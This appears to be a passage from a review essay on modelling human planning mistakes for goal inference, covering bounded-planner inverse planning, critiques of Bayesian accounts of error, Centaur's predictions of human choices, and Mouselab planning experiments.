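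Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did no better than guessing on the gem puzzle and the network attack, because it could not compute the values of so many states. This failure is a strong practical argument for the bounded planner, but it isn't evidence about how people make mistakes. The last column shows results when the method could concentrate on the states in the observed path, which removes most of the computing problem but is impossible when watching someone live. With that help, the softmax model was right more often than Sequential Inverse Plan Search in all four tasks.

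The bounded planner's advantage came earlier. After a quarter of the actions in the gem puzzle, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the right goal first 74% of the time, against 44% for the softmax model with advance knowledge of the path. It also led at that point in the taxi and word-spelling tasks. We would expect this if a few steps can reveal a whole plan. However, the bounded planner itself generated the imperfect paths, with the same settings that the algorithm assumed, which favoured the algorithm.

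Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran the algorithm on paths from five people, who each produced 30 per task. After three-quarters of the actions, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in word spelling. These figures are more informative than agreement with human judges because they measure whether the inferences about real people were correct. But five people is a small sample, and the comparison in the table used only simulated paths, so we can't tell whether the softmax model would have done worse on the human paths.

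The algorithm chooses from a short list of goals, but people can want an unlimited number of things. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* relaxes this restriction by writing goals as short computer programs, which can specify subgoals, the order of steps and constraints on where objects go. It also allows for limited planning at two levels, choosing tasks and working out a robot's detailed movements.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

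People can also fail to carry out a good plan, or lose track of their goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both possibilities to the bounded planner. At each step, the agent has a small probability of doing something other than the next action in its plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It also has a small probability of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "firey" instead of "fiery", and it may later correct itself.

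The type of mistake affects how far someone goes before turning back. If a man walks one step out of his house and returns for his keys, he may have moved too soon. If he walks all the way to the bus stop first, he probably didn't plan for the keys. Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction when they infer someone's goals.

In the first experiment, participants watched 16 animated paths through the gem puzzle. Some paths were optimal. In others, the agent took a few false steps, went back for a key it should have collected earlier, or used up its keys and could no longer reach the gem it wanted. The animations paused at certain points, and participants chose the gem or gems they thought the agent was most likely to want. They earned more money when they gave more probability to the true goal. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of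 18.

The clearest case is an agent that wants a red gem behind two doors. It has one key and could collect two more, but it uses the key on the first door straight away. It then walks up to the second door and is stuck. Participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer get there. The model with mistaken plans and actions gave the same answer. (Alanqary and colleagues left out mistaken goals here because the goals were so simple.)

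The softmax model did the opposite. When the door opened, its probability for the red gem fell and its probability for a yellow gem rose, because the yellow gem was now the only one the agent could reach without a key. The model assumes that the agent has computed the value of every state, and such an agent would hardly ever make the red gem unreachable if that was the gem it wanted. The model therefore treats the mistake as evidence against the goal that led to it. An assistant that reasoned this way would offer the yellow gem to someone who needed help with the red one.

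Across all 16 paths, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 (±0.04) with participants' average judgements, higher than any alternative's. It fitted both kinds of planning mistake best, and much better than the softmax model and another model without planning limits, which both explain all mistakes as slips. On paths with mistaken actions, it did slightly worse than those two.

The softmax model fit the judgements best when its agent's choices were close to random. Its best-fitting β was 0.125, which means the agent chooses a step towards the gem over a step away from it only about 56% of the time. The bounded planner could fit the same judgements with an agent that deviates from its plan on one step in twenty.

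The second experiment used the word-spelling task. Each participant saw 10 of 16 animations in which an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The analysis included 27 of the 32 people recruited. One agent wanted to spell "pear" but built "paer" before correcting itself. Participants identified "pear" as soon as the four letters were in the tower, and they stayed confident while the agent fixed the order. The full model's inferences followed the same pattern. The softmax model gave more probability to words such as "reap", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

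The full model again had the highest overall correlation with participants, at 0.86 (±0.02), and did best on mistaken goals. Other models slightly outperformed it on mistaken plans and actions. Even the softmax model correlated highly with participants on the planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because the agent needed to undo only one or two actions, so these mistakes could easily be mistaken for slips. The bounded planner is therefore most useful when a bad plan continues for some time.

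Participants were better at recognising a goal than at diagnosing what went wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked them whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two animations they saw. Nobody reported a mistake when there wasn't one, and 81% detected real mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word-spelling task. But participants accurately identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Someone can therefore know what another person wants without knowing whether that person needs a better plan or help carrying it out.

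### Observers have limits too

Inferring what someone else intends also takes planning, and the observer may not do all of it. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 participants an agent partway through collecting coloured parts to build a product. There were several parts of each type and colour, so the agent could build the same product in many ways. Participants rated how likely the agent was to be building each of four products.

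Full inverse planning covers all the ways of building each product, so it can rule out a product because the agent would have done better to take a route that the observer hasn't noticed. Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative model gives more weight to plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.916, against 0.765 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning also fitted worse when the agent had more parts left to collect, as we would expect if people can't consider all the remaining routes. A minority of participants reasoned more like the full model.

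This result suggests that human judges might agree with a bounded planner because they didn't think far ahead themselves, rather than because they realised that the agent didn't. Someone who overlooked the second door would also conclude that the agent wanted the red gem. The high detection rate for mistakes in the gem puzzle makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a correlation with judges' answers can't always separate the two possibilities.

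### Estimating how long someone thinks

The bounded planner draws each budget from a distribution that the modeller usually fixes in advance. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead estimates the budget from a person's behaviour. In one example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when it can easily reach both that star and a blue one. In a second maze, where the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, the agent goes to the blue star. A limited search can explain the change, but neither a fixed preference nor the softmax choice rule can, because the value of the best route is the same in both mazes.

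If b is the budget, the probability of an action is

P(action) = Σ_b P(b | person) × P(action | goal, b)

Computing the sum could be slow if every budget required a separate search. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using "anytime" algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search with a budget of 20 also produces the answers for all smaller budgets, so one run is enough.

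Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. Conditions were ideal, because the agents followed the same model that the method fitted. The softmax model was also a weak baseline, since guessing randomly among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to errors in inferring what the agents valued, so the method can estimate someone's budget accurately and still misjudge their goals.

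The second test used 948 games in which one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. A speaker who takes the task literally calls a purple patch "purple", but one who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" if another patch is also purple. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. Jacob and colleagues inferred that the weakest players were purely literal, that stronger ones sometimes thought about the listener, and that speakers went beyond literal descriptions only when the colours were hardest to tell apart.

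These estimates are plausible but hardly improved predictions. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the softmax version 83.9%. When they grouped games by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse (82.7% against 83.5%), and a model with no reasoning about the listener scored 83.3%.

The pattern was similar in chess, where the budget was the number of positions a search program examined before choosing a move. Estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. With budgets that varied by player rating, the model predicted 44.2% of moves. An alternative model that varied how the program explored predicted 43.8%, a fixed search of 100 positions predicted 43.6%, and imitation without search predicted 42.1%.

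A larger estimated budget may reflect a player's better judgement of positions at a glance rather than a longer search, because Jacob and colleagues used the same function to evaluate positions for everyone. Records of thinking time provide a separate check. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12 million games and found that players spent longer on positions where a deeper search led to a better move, and that this tendency was greater in stronger players. This supports the resource-rational criterion more directly than the estimated budgets do, because the criterion predicts when people should think for longer.

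A task also has to be hard enough to reveal how far ahead someone plans. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* simulated planners who looked one, two or three steps ahead. They clicked on a branching diagram to reveal rewards, then chose a path. With two levels of branches, an observer could identify how far ahead the planner looked only a third of the time, no better than guessing. With six levels, the observer could do so 72% of the time.

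If an assistant could estimate the budget, it could time its help. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the agent in the maze might need only a hint at the start, such as "move right", to find the route to the orange star. Jacob adds in MIT News' *To build a better AI helper* that an assistant could step in when a person's past behaviour shows that they are about to make a mistake.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

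A driver may plan carefully on an empty road but react to the next car on a busy one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting the depth of planning change from moment to moment. It builds on a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains one program to imitate people and a second to tell the imitator's actions from theirs. The second program learns a reward function as it trains. The standard version of this method assumes that people consider all future rewards.

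Kim and colleagues train several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, h. Each planner also has its own rough estimate of what lies beyond its horizon. Another program, the router, then learns how much weight each planner should have in a given state s:

P(a | s) = Σ_h P(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, then tested it on episodes they had kept back. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what the person did.

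| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies only between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The third and fourth methods use the same planners, so the difference of 3 to 4 percentage points between them is good evidence that letting planning depth vary within an episode improves predictions. Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to short horizons for pedestrians and to longer ones for drivers. Direct imitation predicted actions better than any method that inferred a reward, but it gives no information about what people want.

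The new method made better predictions than the standard one, but the two inferred similar rewards. Their rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly below the correlations between two runs of the new method, which were about 0.80 and 0.87. The study had no independent record of each person's true reward, so it can't show whether either method's inferences were right.

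Kim and colleagues looked for links between planning depth and personality. Anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant after controlling for their scores in the task. Impulsive drivers increased their depth more near other vehicles, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment, while the corresponding correlation for pedestrians was −0.25 and not significant. Kim and colleagues point out that the signs of both correlations are consistent with impulsive people shifting their depth in the same direction as most people, but by more. However, different training runs gave quite different estimates of the drivers' shifts, so an assistant can't yet learn much about an individual from this measure.

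### Failures without a search

Some mistakes that look like the result of a short search may involve no search at all. In *No Plan, Yet Human*, Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026) studied the Tower of London, a clinical test in which people move coloured beads between three pegs to match a pattern. They used a model designed to control robots. At each step, it picks the move that most directly advances the goal, which may mean clearing a space or freeing a blocked bead, and it never simulates what happens next.

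Migacev and colleagues compared how hard 24 problems were for the robot model and for four groups of people: 155 healthy participants, 51 people with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. For healthy people, a program that searched possible moves predicted the order of difficulty at least as well as the robot model. The robot model did better for the other groups, most clearly for people with Parkinson's disease.

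The search program in this comparison was crude. It explored every possibility in order of distance from the start and the goal, whereas a bounded planner runs a short, selective search. Migacev and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which planners that adapt how far they look ahead best explained healthy people's behaviour. A bounded planner limited to very little computation would also rely almost entirely on its rough estimate of the distance to the goal, so it might fail on much the same problems as the robot model.

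The difference could still matter for helping someone. A person who searches but stops too soon may benefit from more time. More time may not help a person who only reacts to what is in front of her, and she may need someone to point out the next subgoal.

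## The case against Bayesian accounts of human error

A modeller who explains a mistake in Bayesian terms can choose the person's prior, her utilities, the noise in her estimates and how much effort thinking takes her. Critics object that this much freedom lets a modeller make almost any behaviour look sensible. Some suspect that people follow simple rules and never represent probabilities. Programs trained on millions of recorded choices also now often predict people's behaviour better than theories of how they think.

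### Two explanations for one search

The woman with the lost phone looked in the kitchen first because she thought there was a 50% chance that it was there. But a modeller could instead explain her choice by saying that she had no idea where it was and gave each place a 25% chance. In this explanation, she started with the kitchen because she most wanted to find the phone there. She wanted to make tea, and she hated going out to the car.

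| Place | First account: prior | First account: value of finding it there | Second account: prior | Second account: value of finding it there | Expected utility of looking, on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50% | 10 | 25% | 20 | 3 |
| Coat | 30% | 10 | 25% | 12 | 1.4 |
| Bedroom | 15% | 10 | 25% | 6 | 0.2 |
| Car | 5% | 10 | 25% | 2 | −0.6 |

The two accounts agree because the expected utility depends only on the product of probability and value. At any β, the softmax choice rule therefore gives the same probabilities for where she looks first. If she always takes the best next look, both accounts also predict the same order of search, however long the phone stays missing. On the first account she went wrong because she had a false belief about the car, and on the second because she didn't like going there.

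The flatmate could tell the accounts apart by offering to check one place and bring her the phone. If the first account is right, she would ask the flatmate to try the kitchen. If the second is right, she would have no preference, because she would no longer have to go anywhere. But a modeller who has seen only the search can choose either account.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that psychologists have often used this freedom. They describe models from several areas of research in which researchers chose priors, likelihoods or utilities to suit data they already had. They argue that if the data had been different, another Bayesian model would have led to the same conclusion, that people are close to optimal. They also object that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler ones. Any theory in which people are reasonably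 good at a task will predict much the same behaviour, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that people use anything like Bayes' rule.

Jones and Love (2011) argue in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that a model's predictions often depend less on Bayes' rule, which is simple, than on which hypotheses the person is assumed to consider and how the answer is approximated. They say that modellers don't clearly separate their claims about the mind from details of the computation. Modellers also tend to make assumptions about people's environment without measuring it.

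Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that other ways of modelling the mind are just as flexible. Neural network modellers can choose a network's structure, learning rule and training examples. A Bayesian has to state the corresponding choices openly, which makes them easier to criticise. For example, how easily people recognise a word depends on the logarithm of its frequency. Network modellers build in the logarithm because it fits the data, whereas one Bayesian model of reading derives the effect by treating a word's frequency as its prior probability.

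Griffiths and colleagues also deny that the usual aim is to show that people are optimal. They work out the best solution to a problem and compare it with what people do, because a match may explain why people behave that way. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues similarly argue that no one holds the extreme position Jones and Love attack. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis maintain that researchers do in practice treat a successful model as evidence that people are optimal.

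The comparison with neural networks shows that Bayesian models aren't unusually flexible, but it doesn't help decide between the two accounts of the search. To decide between them, the modeller has to fix some of the modelling choices before looking at the behaviour.

### Fixing the prior in advance

If the flatmate had noted where the phone turned up the last hundred times it went missing, the modeller could use those frequencies as the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did something like this in 2006, when they measured how everyday quantities are distributed and used those distributions as priors to predict people's guesses. Griffiths and colleagues cite this as a case where the modellers could not adjust the prior to fit the answers.

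Sometimes the problem itself supplies the prior, and people still go wrong. In an example from Bowers and Davis, 0.5% of patients have a disease. A test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is

0.005 × 0.995 / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) = 33%

Bowers and Davis cite a 1982 report by Eddy in which 95 out of 100 doctors judged such a probability to be about as high as the test's detection rate, which here would be 99.5%.

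This error is hard to explain by the cognitive noise that Enke and Graeber describe. With a default answer of 50%, their formula predicts an average answer between 33% and 50%, however noisy the doctors' thinking is. A modeller could set the default near 100%, but the critics object to such adjustments when there is no independent evidence for them. A simpler explanation is that the doctors confused the chance of a positive test given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test.

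### Recovering the prior from people's errors

When nobody can measure a person's prior, researchers may still be able to infer it from the pattern of that person's errors. But Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of assumptions can produce indistinguishable data. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, proved when this happens and how experimenters can usually avoid it.

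In Hahn and colleagues' main example, a person sees a tilted bar and reports its angle. The researcher wants to know the person's prior over angles, how precisely she perceives each angle, and her loss function, which sets how much worse a large error is than a small one. Hahn and colleagues consider losses that grow with the error raised to some power p. When p = 2, she minimises her average squared error.

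The precision is the easiest to recover. If she perceives angles precisely, her answers to two slightly different bars will hardly overlap. But the prior and the loss function can be confounded when the noise is small and equal on every trial. A person with exponent p₁ then behaves just like one with exponent p₂ whose prior is

new prior ∝ old prior × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely she perceives each angle. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. Someone who minimises squared errors and thinks all angles equally likely will then give the same answers as someone who minimises the fourth power of her errors and thinks vertical bars twice as likely as diagonal ones. This is the same ambiguity as in the search for the phone, where one assumption could compensate for another.

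An experimenter can usually identify which combination of prior and loss function explains a person's bias by varying the noise, for example by showing some bars more briefly, because different combinations predict different changes in the bias. Hahn and colleagues prove that two small levels of noise are enough to identify the combination for almost all models of this kind, given enough trials. In their simulations, going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

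They also reanalysed an experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the best- and worst-fitting loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood. With the same number of trials split between two durations, the difference could exceed 20. The full data favoured a nearly flat prior and a loss function with an exponent much higher than the 2 used in the popular squared error.

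The flat prior matched the angles shown in the experiment, while the precision of people's perception matched how common each angle is in images of the world. A modeller who had used the frequencies in those images as the prior would have been wrong. Measuring an environment therefore constrains a model only if the modeller also has a reason to choose that environment.

The theorem has exceptions, and one matters for judgements about money. If discrimination gets worse in proportion to the size of a quantity, and the prior is a bell curve over the quantity's logarithm, varying the noise doesn't separate the prior from the loss function. Khaw and colleagues make both assumptions in their model of small gambles, although their participants chose between amounts instead of estimating them. Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the range of quantities people get used to, which solved the problem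 in a simulation of people judging time intervals.

These results rest on the assumption that people are Bayesian, so they can't show that it is true. They also concern single quantities, such as an angle or a length of time. How well researchers can infer the limits on someone's planning depends even more on the task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* found no single environment that was best for every purpose. Separating a person's goals from flaws in their planning is harder still.

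### Simple rules without probabilities

The woman would also have gone to the kitchen if she had followed a simple rule such as "look where it usually is." Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study "fast-and-frugal" heuristics think people often rely on rules like this, which use little information but work well in the situations where people apply them. Such a rule can be useful without being optimal, and it need not involve any probabilities.

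One well-known rule, take-the-best, bases a decision on the most informative consideration and ignores the rest. Suppose someone has to choose between two gambles whose payoffs depend on the colour of a ball. One colour has an 85% chance of coming up and three others have 5% each. Looking up a payoff takes effort, and she would need all eight to calculate both expected values. With take-the-best, she looks up only the two payoffs for the most likely colour and picks the gamble with the larger one.

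If the payoffs are independent draws from the same bell curve, the full calculation's average advantage over a random choice is proportional to √(0.85² + 3 × 0.05²), or 0.854, and take-the-best's is proportional to 0.85. Take-the-best therefore gets 99.5% of the benefit with a quarter of the information. If the four colours were equally likely, it would get only half the benefit.

Simple rules can beat rules that weigh more considerations even when information takes no effort to collect, because people have to learn from limited experience how much each consideration matters. Suppose the true effects of some minor considerations vary around zero with a variance of 1, and a person can estimate each effect with an error variance of 2. Ignoring these considerations gives an average squared error of 1, while taking the estimates at face value gives 2. A Bayesian who knew both variances would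 multiply each estimate by a third and reduce the error to 0.67. But if she thought the effects had a variance of 4, she would multiply each estimate by two-thirds, and her error would be 1, the same as if she had ignored the considerations. A simple rule is most attractive when people have no good basis for a prior.

Resource rationality is one way to combine the two approaches. Fuchs and colleagues describe a study that attached a penalty to each look at a payoff and worked out the best way to decide. When the stakes were low, the best strategy was take-the-best if one outcome was much more likely than the others, and a random choice if the outcomes were about equally likely. Higher stakes justified more effort. The behaviour of 200 online participants matched these predictions.

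A critic could reply that any rule looks optimal under some assumption about the effort of thinking. This objection is good when a theory only explains a rule that researchers already know people use. It is weaker here because the theory also predicted when people would switch rules. Experiments on planning can test such predictions in more detail.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model and a heuristic can both be right. Aerodynamics explains how a bird's wings keep it in the air, and anatomy explains how its muscles and bones move them. Similarly, a Bayesian model describes the problem a person solves, and a heuristic may describe how she solves it. She could approximate Bayes' rule by recalling past cases and giving more weight to those that resemble the present one. The cases she remembers would serve as the prior and their resemblance to the present case would serve as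 the likelihood, though she wouldn't calculate either.

This is a good defence of Bayesian models of what people do well, but a weaker defence of Bayesian models of mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues themselves note that a correct account of the mechanism should fit behaviour better than an account of the problem alone, which can't capture how the mechanism makes people depart from the best solution. For example, someone who uses take-the-best will overlook a 5% chance of ruin, even if she would care a great deal about it.

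### Errors in perception

Psychologists have often found perception to be close to optimal. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* notes that people combine different sources of sensory information almost as well as possible, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. But there are many exceptions, which Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected in a 2018 review of suboptimal perceptual decisions.

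*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists several such failures. In some experiments, people relied too heavily on one sense. In others, they searched less well than they could have when the objects in view were correlated, or looked too rarely in the places with the highest rewards. Humans and monkeys also fell short of the optimum in a relatively simple task of sorting images into categories.

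*The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which people chose between several possibilities. In all four, the best explanation was that most of the sensory information was lost before it reached the decision stage. This is a serious problem for a theory in which people update a full set of probabilities, because Bayes' rule requires the evidence for every possibility, including those that seem unlikely at first.

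A Bayesian might reply that the person uses the right strategy but carries it out imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* tests this by comparing models that combine different decision strategies with different sources of imprecision. Optimality is then one of several hypotheses, and the comparison can distinguish a wrong strategy from a right one carried out imprecisely. Griffiths and colleagues point out that such comparisons are common, and cite a study that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones.

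*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* attributes errors of judgement to people's failure to notice noise in their own thinking. If this is right, it challenges the view that biases come from sensible corrections for noise, since people can't correct for noise they don't notice. But they must notice some of it, because Enke and Graeber's participants often reported doubts about their own valuations.

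### Programs that predict without explaining

Another test of these theories is how well a model can predict people without them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe a 2021 study in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories missed. It learned the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, without having it built in. It also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on its context in ways that no theory had described.

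*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to many tasks at once. Binz and colleagues translated 160 psychology experiments into plain text, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. They used this collection, Psych-101, to train Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama. They trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%.

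Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised models built by psychologists. It predicted choices better in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model. It also did better when they changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a task that had only two in its training data. With the third option, Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, while the specialised model gave them 38%, not much better than guessing.

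These differences are large, but the specialised models included prospect theory and models of trial-and-error learning, so the results count against existing theories in general, not Bayesian ones in particular.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models came from patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same button five times may well press it again, whatever the task. Centaur could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but it did worse than them in other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

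Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J", Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, even though a program that followed the order would have predicted people's choices very poorly. When they left only the previous choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks. But its predictions got worse in every case, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

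Oh and Gobet followed up on these criticisms in 2026 with a broader test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information from 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. They lost all of it when Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". So on average, the models could not beat guessing from previous choices alone, even if they could on some of the tasks that earlier critics had chosen. This is good evidence that such models don't use only shortcuts, though Oh and Gobet did not run this test on Centaur.

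In one study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the study's 14 models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training.

Other critics accept the predictions but doubt that they explain anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating a match with human behaviour as evidence that a model works like the mind. Binz and colleagues themselves describe predicting behaviour as a step towards a theory of the mind, and hope Centaur will help researchers develop one.

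Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. If a theory predicts much less of it than the trained model does, the theory is missing something systematic. In one study they describe, a network trained on 82.8 million moves in the game four-in-a-row revealed consistent failures in a model that assumes players search ahead using rules of thumb. Researchers could test a bounded-planner model in the same way. But we can't use Centaur to determine whether a choice was a mistake, because it predicts what people do without inferring what they want.

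### What would count against the Bayesian programme

Griffiths and colleagues say that an experiment can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the general approach, just as no single observation could refute the germ theory of disease. They would give up on the approach if its models constantly needed repairs and produced few new predictions that experiments confirmed. This standard is reasonable, but people could still disagree about how many repairs are too many.

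A stricter test would fix the model in advance. Researchers could estimate a person's prior and noise in one set of conditions, then change the stakes or the time available and predict her errors without refitting anything. It would count against the Bayesian programme if simple rules with no more adjustable parameters regularly predicted those errors better, if people's biases stayed the same when the noise that supposedly caused them changed, or if a person seemed to need a different prior for every task, even when nothing in her experience explained the differences.

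Bayesian explanations have passed some tests of this kind. Enke and Graeber's participants gave answers closer to the middle when the problems became harder, as the model predicts. The doctors are a harder case. If a Bayesian explains their answers by an unusual prior, that prior should also predict how other doctors will answer when the disease is more common or the test is less accurate.

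## What planning experiments show about people

Planning experiments are a good way to test a model that researchers have fixed in advance, because the experimenter designs the whole problem, including every reward, and knows the best plan. She can sometimes also make people's thinking visible.

Planning experiments bear on three claims: that people's planning is limited, that they use their limited planning well, and that they represent uncertainty as Bayes' rule requires. One can be true without the others. For example, someone who plans only two steps ahead may be wrong to stop there. Someone else may stop in the right place by following a rule of thumb that doesn't involve probabilities.

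### Planning with a mouse

A person's moves reveal little about the thinking behind them. In a task with only eight possible routes, a participant could have considered the points along them in more than 2.7 billion ways. Mouselab-MDP, an experimental task from 2017, makes this thinking observable. Participants see a map of connected points, each with a hidden gain or loss, and can click on a point to see its value before choosing a route. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) treats each click as a planning operation, on the grounds that people click on a point because they are considering it as they plan.

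Clicks take time or money, so there is a best way to use them. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers find it by solving a decision problem in which each action is a mental operation, in this case a click.

Suppose a participant must choose between two routes, each with one hidden reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10, all equally likely. Without clicking to reveal a reward, she can expect 0 from either route. If she clicks on one, she can take that route when its reward is positive (7.5 on average) and the other route when it is negative, which raises her expected reward to 3.75. The value of a second click depends on what the first one revealed.

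| First click reveals | What could change her mind | Expected gain from a second click |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | 0 |
| 5 | The other route holds 10 | 1.25 |
| −5 | The other route holds −10 | 1.25 |
| −10 | Nothing | 0 |

If a click costs 1, she should click again only after a 5 or a −5. If it costs 2, she should always stop after one click.

In the first of four online experiments, 95 people played 25 rounds of a larger version. They guided a cartoon spider through three moves and had to wait three seconds after every click. On average, they earned 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random and 0.92 less than they could have with the same number of clicks. This is about 84% of the possible gain over random clicking. They explored the route that looked best so far with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The best strategy also favors that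 route, but less consistently when clicking is less of a burden. As expected from this strategy, participants who clicked more explored the best-looking route less consistently.

Participants were less good at knowing when to stop planning. The best strategy stops mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best. This lead affected people's decisions to stop about a third as strongly as it would under the best strategy, although they responded to the value of the best route almost as much as they should have. Random noise would have weakened both effects, so it doesn't explain why one was much weaker than the other.

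The alternatives to the optimal strategy were 48 rules of thumb. Each combined one of three orders of search with any combination of four shortcuts, such as stopping at the first route that is good enough. The optimal strategy predicted behaviour better overall and was the best fit for 45 of the 95 participants. Rules that explore the most promising route first were the best fit for 41, and other models for the remaining 9. The two leading models are hard to tell apart because always exploring the most promising route is nearly optimal in this task.

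The second experiment distinguished between them by changing where the large gains and losses lay. It used four paths of five steps each and had 298 participants. When the large amounts could be anywhere, the best strategy was again to explore the most promising path. When they were all on the first steps, it was best to compare the first steps of different paths, and when they were all on the last steps, it was best to follow a path to its end. Participants changed their order of search in the same way, which no single fixed order can explain.

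In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any point, including the last one on a route. When the largest amounts were at the end, they tended to look there first. But when all points had the same range of rewards, they preferred to start at the beginning and work forwards. They made 92.4% of their clicks on points that followed one they had already seen, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy. This habit did little harm, since a planner that only searches forwards can do almost as well as the best strategy.

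In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip between cities with unknown hotel prices. The best strategy predicted their searches better than the alternatives only after the modellers added the same forward habit. Across the four experiments, it beat the rules of thumb in seven of the eight settings.

These results are good evidence that people adapt how they search. They are weaker evidence that people search the right amount, because nobody knows how unpleasant a participant finds the three-second wait that comes with each click. The modellers estimated this from each participant's own behaviour, so someone who clicked far too little would look like someone who hates waiting.

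A fee for each click removes much of this freedom. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* charges such a fee and scores each strategy by its expected reward minus the fees. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) pairs each of two reward ranges with each of two fees per click, so a resource-rational person should click most when rewards vary widely and the fee is low. People look less impressive by this stricter standard. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* cites earlier research in which many people found Mouselab tasks challenging, and it tries to teach people better strategies.

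### Leaving things off the mental map

Mouselab gives everyone the same map and asks where they look on it. People may also save effort by simplifying the map before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified map a construal. Their theory, value-guided construal, gives each construal c the value

VOR(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of objects in c

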